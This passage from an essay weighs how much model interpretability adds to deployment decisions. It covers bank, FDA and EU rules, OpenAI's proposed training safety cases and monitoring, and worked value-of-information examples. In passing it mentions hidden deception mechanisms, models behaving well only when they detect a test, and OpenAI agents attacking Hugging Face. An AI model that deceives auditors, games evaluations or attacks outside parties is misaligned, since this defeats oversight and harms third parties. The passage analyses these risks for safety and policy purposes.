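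The disagreement is partly about whether incomplete understanding gives any protection against unknown faults. Barez and colleagues describe a hypothetical audit that examines 30 per cent of a model's computation and finds no mechanism for deception, though one could exist in the other 70 per cent. A complete account wouldn't have this gap, but they warn that waiting for one before every release might be impractical and would delay useful systems and the experience gained from running them. They expect looking inside models to remain necessary in the near future for diagnosing failures that behavioural tests miss.

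Yet they also write that the assumption that understanding a model's mechanisms makes it safer is "largely untested". They therefore ask whether each method helps with a practical task, such as detecting deception, and whether people could do that task equally well without it. *AuditBench* and the study of natural behaviour both include such comparisons, and in both the methods that required fewer resources did at least as well overall. Barez and colleagues advise researchers to report exactly how much of a model they examined. An auditor who has checked the most influential tenth of a model's internal connections should say that she found no deceptive mechanism among those, rather than that the model has none.

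## What explanation could add to deployment decisions, and what it is worth

Banks, hospitals and AI companies have to approve or reject models before researchers settle how much a model's internals reveal, and regulators tell them what evidence to collect. Many of the rules mention explanation, but usually in the sense of a description of the model's design or the reasons for a single decision. Hardly any require someone to identify the mechanism in the model or the mechanism in the world.

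### What regulators ask for

American banks use models to decide who gets a loan and to estimate how much they could lose. From 2011, federal supervisors expected banks to check each model's "conceptual soundness", including whether published research and sound industry practice supported the theory behind it. On 17 April 2026, they replaced this guidance with the Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management*. Conceptual soundness still covers a model's design, assumptions and data, but the new guidance says that evaluating the theory "may be important for some models", while interpretability measures or comparisons with other models may be more practical for others. A bank can therefore approve a credit model without a theory of why people default, as long as it checks the forecasts against outcomes and keeps monitoring them.

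The new guidance has little force. According to KPMG's *Model Risk Management Revised Interagency Guidance* (2026), supervisors won't criticise a bank merely for departing from it, but may if poor management of models leads to unsafe practices or breaks the law. The guidance also excludes generative and agentic AI, which are among the hardest models to explain, although the agencies plan to request information about them. Orrick's *Agencies Overhaul Model Risk Management Guidance for Banks* (2026) notes that the agencies withdrew older guidance on credit scoring at the same time. A separate law still requires American lenders to give rejected applicants specific reasons.

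In medicine, an explanation can help exempt software from regulation as a device. A 2016 law exempts software that only advises doctors if it meets four criteria, listed in Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026). One is that doctors can independently review the basis for a recommendation, so that they don't have to rely mainly on the software. The FDA reissued its interpretation of the law in January 2026 as *Clinical Decision Support Software*. The law firm Faegre Drinker (2026) warns developers that the more their software is a "black box" to doctors, the more likely the FDA is to call it a device.

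An opaque model that counts as a medical device is allowed if its maker shows that it is safe and effective, which the maker can do largely with test results. The FDA thus accepts a basis for the model's recommendations that doctors can review in place of some of its own scrutiny. This is reasonable only if doctors can recognise a bad basis, as they did with the asthma rule.

In its draft guidance *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Device Software Functions* (2025), the FDA recommends what makers should document for AI models that are medical devices. The law firm DLA Piper (2025) reports that the agency wants people besides the users to understand a device's architecture and logic. A maker could fully describe a neural network's architecture without knowing which features the network relies on. The draft is not binding, and the FDA later put the final version on the lower-priority "B-list"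 of its planned guidance.

The FDA has also dealt with the problem that each retraining produces a new function. *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices* (Brown and Szewczyk, 2025) describes final guidance that lets a maker get a plan for future changes approved in advance, then make those changes without a new application for each one. The plan has to specify how the maker will test the changes, but the maker doesn't have to explain how the retrained network works.

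The European Union's AI Act of 2024 goes further than either set of American rules. Suppliers of "high-risk" systems, such as those used in hiring or credit, must make them transparent enough for the organisations using them to interpret the outputs. People seriously affected by a decision based on such a system can demand an explanation of the system's role and the main elements of the decision. According to the National Law Review, an amendment that took effect in July 2026 postponed the high-risk duties to 2 December 2027, or to 2 August 2028 for AI in products already covered by EU safety law. The right to an explanation depends on the same high-risk category, so it will probably have little effect before then.

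European data protection law already gives people some rights of this kind. An Austrian woman was refused a mobile phone contract after an automated credit check. In February 2025 the EU's Court of Justice held that she was entitled to know how her data had been used, and that a complicated formula would not be an adequate answer. It might be enough to tell her how different data would have changed the result. A company can find that out by editing her record and running the model again, without understanding how it works.

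The AI Act mainly requires documentation for general-purpose models, and for the most capable ones it also requires evaluations, adversarial testing and incident reports. Companies' own policies rely on similar evidence. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* describes both evaluations designed to bring out a model's full capabilities and conditions for halting development if safeguards are inadequate.

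### Safety cases before training

After its agents attacked Hugging Face, OpenAI proposed a stricter procedure that would begin during training, in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September 2026. Developers would have to document the safety of every frontier run of reinforcement learning, or training by trial and error, before continuing it.

Ideally, the documentation would amount to a safety case, which *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. Safety cases come from industries where failures can kill people. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) had already proposed them as one way for developers to explain why they think a system is safe enough. A safety case doesn't have to explain how the system works, though. For instance,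 if a model runs on computers with no connection to the outside world, engineers can argue that it can't attack another company, whatever happens inside the model.

Most of OpenAI's guidelines follow this approach. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* reports that they cover alignment training, containment and monitoring. Developers would try to break out of their own test environments, track whether models recognise tests, and keep tamper-proof records of the agents' activity. The guidelines apply only to reinforcement learning, not to the use of finished models.

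In *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, a report for the Chinese financial site Wallstreetcn, 卜 describes the approval procedure. Someone outside the training team looks for flaws in the safety case and writes a dissent, and the team has to respond. The head of research, the head of safety and the chief scientist then review the case, and any one of them can stop the run.

OpenAI asks for a mechanism only after a serious incident, when researchers should look for the root cause in the training process. They could remove one part of the training and see whether the behaviour disappears, or rerun the model from a chosen point to see how often it repeats the behaviour. This new rule would give developers causal evidence about why training went wrong, but usually too late to prevent the first incident.

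In *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned* (2026), the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz calls the full version a good aspirational list, but doubts that completing it would amount to a safety case for a sufficiently advanced system. He worries about relying on a list of risks. OpenAI calls safety cases an "aspirational north star" and concedes that they will be hard to make as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power. According to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), by November the company had begun using safety cases and required a safety review before a model moved to the next stage.

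| Decision | Explanation required or recommended | What test results can establish | Force |
|---|---|---|---|
| American bank approves a model | Design, assumptions and limits; theory for some models | Whether forecasts match outcomes | Guidance only |
| Medical software seeks exemption from device rules | A basis that doctors can review | Not enough alone | Law |
| FDA authorises an AI device | The device's logic and how to use its outputs | Safety and effectiveness | Law, with the AI guidance still in draft when last listed |
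| Company supplies a high-risk system in the EU | Enough to interpret outputs; reasons for individual decisions | Accuracy and robustness | Law, from December 2027 or August 2028 |
| OpenAI continues a training run | Root cause after a serious incident | Alignment, containment and monitoring | Company policy |

### Putting a price on an explanation

Whether these bodies should ask for more depends on how often an explanation would lead them to a better decision. Economists call the average improvement the value of information. A small example with invented numbers shows what this value depends on.

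Suppose a company has a model that will earn 10 if it is sound and lose 100 if it has a hidden defect. The chance of a defect is 5 per cent. If the company deploys the model without further study, it can expect

0.95 × 10 − 0.05 × 100 = 4.5.

It could first pay researchers to examine the model's mechanism. Their study would catch 60 per cent of defects but would also raise a false alarm about 10 per cent of sound models. If the company deploys only when there is no alarm, it can expect

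0.95 × 0.9 × 10 − 0.05 × 0.4 × 100 = 6.55.

The study is therefore worth up to 2.05, and the company should refuse to pay more.

Now suppose a defect would cost only 20. Deploying without a study is then worth 8.5. An alarm still raises the chance of a defect from 5 to 24 per cent, because 3 per cent of all models are defective and set off the alarm, while 9.5 per cent are sound and set it off anyway. But even after an alarm, deployment is worth

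0.76 × 10 − 0.24 × 20 = 2.8,

which is better than nothing. The company would deploy whatever the researchers found, so the study is worth nothing to it. The researchers might still have learned something true and interesting about the model.

The general formula, for a company that would otherwise deploy, is

value of study = p·s·L − (1 − p)·f·G,

or zero if that is negative. Here p is the chance of a defect, s the share of defects the study catches, L the loss from a defect, f the rate of false alarms and G the gain from a sound model. With a loss of 100, the study is worthless if fewer than about 1.6 per cent of models have a defect. Nobody knows this percentage for most real models, for the same reasons that published failures don't reveal a failure rate.

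Higher stakes make the study more valuable only up to a point.

| Loss from a defect | Best result without the study | Best result with it | Value of the study |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 8.50 | 8.50 | 0 |
| 100 | 4.50 | 6.55 | 2.05 |
| 190 | 0 | 4.75 | 4.75 |
| 300 | 0 (don't deploy) | 2.55 | 2.55 |
| 500 | 0 (don't deploy) | 0 (don't deploy) | 0 |

At a loss of 300, the company would deploy the model only after a clean result from a study. At 500, it wouldn't deploy the model even then, because the study misses 40 per cent of defects. A mediocre explanation is therefore most useful when the decision is already close, and it can't justify releasing a system whose failure would be catastrophic.

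### When cheaper evidence is enough

An ordinary test might also catch some defects. Suppose one catches half of them and never gives a false alarm. With a loss of 100, the test alone raises the expected result from 4.5 to 7. If the study then catches 60 per cent of the remaining defects, it adds only 0.55. If it mostly finds the same defects as the test, and catches only 30 per cent of the rest, it adds nothing.

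In the audits of planted faults, tools that read a model's internals did no better overall than the best tools without that access. A tool with a lower success rate could still be worth using if it found faults that testers couldn't trigger, such as a response to one secret combination of inputs, or good behaviour that appears only when the model detects a test.

The study's value also depends on whether people can undo the harm. Suppose the company monitors the model and can withdraw it after a defect has done a tenth of its damage. The loss falls from 100 to 10, so deployment is worth 9 without any study, and the study is worth nothing. GPT-4o's flattery was roughly this kind of problem, because OpenAI could reverse it within days. Monitoring would help much less if a hospital had wrongly sent an asthmatic patient home.

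An explanation can also guide what the company does after an alarm. If the researchers name the defect they suspect, engineers can test for it directly and release the model if it isn't there. The bias auditors in the previous section worked this way. With a perfect follow-up test, the company would no longer lose sound models to false alarms, and the study's value would rise from 2.05 to 3. An explanation may also show which uses are safe, so the company can restrict the model instead of abandoning it.

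### Zittrain's register of debts

Zittrain wants society to keep a balance sheet of its intellectual debts. Organisations would record where they rely on answers that nobody can explain, so that researchers could work on the most dangerous ones first. He thinks health predictions deserve a theory, but if a model invents a good pizza with peanut butter and banana, he is happy for people to eat it without one.

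Banks already keep something similar. The Federal Reserve describes a comprehensive inventory of models as common industry practice, and its guidance covers the combined risk from models that depend on one another or share assumptions. This risk is close to the one Zittrain worries about in interacting systems, although each inventory covers only one bank. A public register would also help researchers calculate failure rates by showing how many models were in use.

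A register alone would not provide explanations, so Zittrain also suggests escrow. Once a model reached a certain level of public use, its owner would deposit a copy of it and its data for academics to study. He compares this with patents, which inventors receive in exchange for publishing their methods, and with building plans that a city keeps open to inspection.

Escrow would have been most useful for models that were secret but easy to understand. Outside researchers could have read the 45 queries behind Google Flu Trends, and hospitals could have seen how Epic had defined sepsis. Escrow would do less for large language models, since researchers can already download the weights of many of them and still can't explain them. A deposited copy would also be a target for thieves, and the owner could not simply deposit patients' records with it. Allowing approved researchers to run experiments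 on the owner's computers might achieve most of the benefit with less risk.

### The argument that the research is urgent

Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, argued in *The Urgency of Interpretability* (April 2025) that researchers were in a race to understand AI systems before they became extremely capable. He expected such systems as early as 2026 or 2027 and thought it unacceptable for people to remain ignorant of how they worked. In the long run, he wanted something like a brain scan that would reveal a wide range of faults, including tendencies to deceive people or seek power. Anthropic aimed for interpretability to "reliably detect most model problems" by 2027.

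He asked companies and academics to put more people on the problem, and governments to require companies to disclose their safety practices. He also supported limiting exports of advanced chips to China, partly because a lead over rivals would give democratic countries some time to work on interpretability before building the most powerful systems. As evidence of progress, he cited an exercise in which several teams, some of them using interpretability tools, found a fault that another team had planted in a model.

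The example above is the best reason to take his argument seriously. At a loss of 500, a study that catches 60 per cent of defects is worth nothing. If it caught 90 per cent with the same rate of false alarms, the company could deploy after a clean result and expect 6.05. Research that looks useless for the most dangerous systems today could therefore become very valuable if it made the tools good enough, and a company that waits until it needs them will have started too late. But modest progress might never be enough to help with those systems. The evidence since his essay shows that the tools can help diagnose failures after they happen but do little better than ordinary testing at predicting them, so the 2027 goal looks optimistic.

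Three months after the essay, the US government's AI Action Plan took up part of the argument. It stated that developers often can't explain why a language model produced a particular output, and that this makes AI hard to use in defence and other settings where lives are at stake. It recommended a research programme led by the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency on interpretability, control and robustness, and a contest in which academics would look for faults in AI systems. The plan did not give the programme a budget.

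### Who would pay, and how much they pay now

Economists have argued since about 1960 that companies spend too little on basic research, because competitors can use the results without paying. Suppose a method for examining models costs 100 to develop and would be worth 2.05 to each of 100 companies. Together the companies would gain 205, but no single company would pay 100 to gain 2.05.

Companies may also ignore harm to other people. If a defect costs society 100 and the developer has to pay only 20, the developer is in the second version of the example, where it would deploy whatever the study found. The study is worth 2.05 to society, although it is worth nothing to the company that would have to commission it. In the attack on Hugging Face, for example, some of the damage fell on a company that had no part in OpenAI's evaluation.

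These are good arguments for public funding or for making developers pay for the harm they cause. They are weaker arguments for interpretability in particular, because shared test sets, incident databases and trials also produce knowledge that competitors can use for free. Some companies do fund and publish research on model internals, and Amodei expects it to bring Anthropic business from customers who need explanations for decisions.

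It is hard to establish how much anyone spends, because AI companies don't usually publish a separate figure for interpretability. A few grants and investments give some idea of the scale:

- In 2024 the US National Science Foundation gave $9 million to a project led by Northeastern University, which lets academics experiment on the internals of models too large for them to run themselves.
- In April 2025 the interpretability company Goodfire raised $50 million from investors, including Anthropic.
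- In July 2025 the UK AI Security Institute and its partners announced £15 million for research on alignment, of which interpretability is only one part.

Adding these figures would not give a total for the field, because Goodfire's money pays for a business as well as research, and the British fund covers many other topics.

### What else the money could buy

Trials can be expensive too. Thomas Moore and colleagues estimated in 2018 that the median pivotal trial behind a new American drug cost $19 million, about twice the grant to Northeastern. A trial of screening software might cost much less or much more, depending on how many patients it needs and how long researchers follow them. Its results would also apply to only one system, whereas a reliable method of finding defects could work on many.

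Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) reports that OpenAI's new monitoring adds an estimated 20 per cent to the computing needed to run the models it covers. The system reads the model's internal activity at every step and passes suspicious cases to automated investigators, which examine the agent's actions and available reasoning. OpenAI aims to raise an alert within 30 minutes. Some of the money spent on monitoring therefore goes towards reading the model's internal activity, but this produces alerts rather than an explanation of how the model works.

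A hospital with a limited budget should probably start by testing a model on its own recent patients. This gives the hospital a result it can act on, and it would have exposed the first Epic model's weakness if the testers had counted only early predictions. If the model will change how doctors treat patients, research into the disease is probably a better investment than research into the network.

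For a company that trains frontier models, by contrast, research on model internals has a real chance of improving deployment decisions. Testers can't reproduce every task the company's agents might attempt, a model may recognise their tests, and a single failure could do serious harm. The company still needs containment and monitoring while it waits for the results of that research.

### The danger of a reassuring explanation

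Many of the rules described above assume that people who can see the basis for a model's answer will notice when it is wrong. Sarah Jabbour and colleagues tested this in 2023 with 457 American hospital clinicians, who diagnosed patients with breathing failure from written cases and X-rays. Without help, the clinicians were right 73 per cent of the time. A deliberately biased model lowered their accuracy by 11.3 percentage points. When the model also showed which parts of the X-ray had influenced it, their accuracy still fell by 9.1 points, and the difference between the two drops was small enough to be due to chance. The highlighted areas were sometimes plainly irrelevant to the diagnosis, but this didn't reliably make the clinicians wary.

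The experiment tested a simple kind of explanation and used short written cases, so doctors might be more careful with real patients. Still, the experiment is a reason to doubt that a law requiring explanations will protect people unless someone checks that the explanations help users catch mistakes. In a separate experiment, Gagan Bansal and colleagues (2021) found that explanations made people more likely to accept an AI system's recommendation whether or not it was correct.

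Developers can make the same mistake with an audit. The earlier study catches 60 per cent of defects, but the company might believe that it catches 95 per cent. After a clean result, the company would then put the chance of a defect at about 0.3 per cent, when it is really 2.3 per cent. If a defect would cost 500, the company would deploy, expecting to gain about 7 on each model, but would lose about 1.5 on average. It would have done better without the study, because it would then have kept the model back.

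A clean result can also do harm if it leads the company to relax other safeguards. Suppose the company stops monitoring models that pass the study, so that missed defects last longer. If this raises the loss from a missed defect from the original 100 to more than about 200, the company is worse off than if it had never commissioned the study. It could avoid this by continuing to monitor those models until the study's predictions had a track record on new models.
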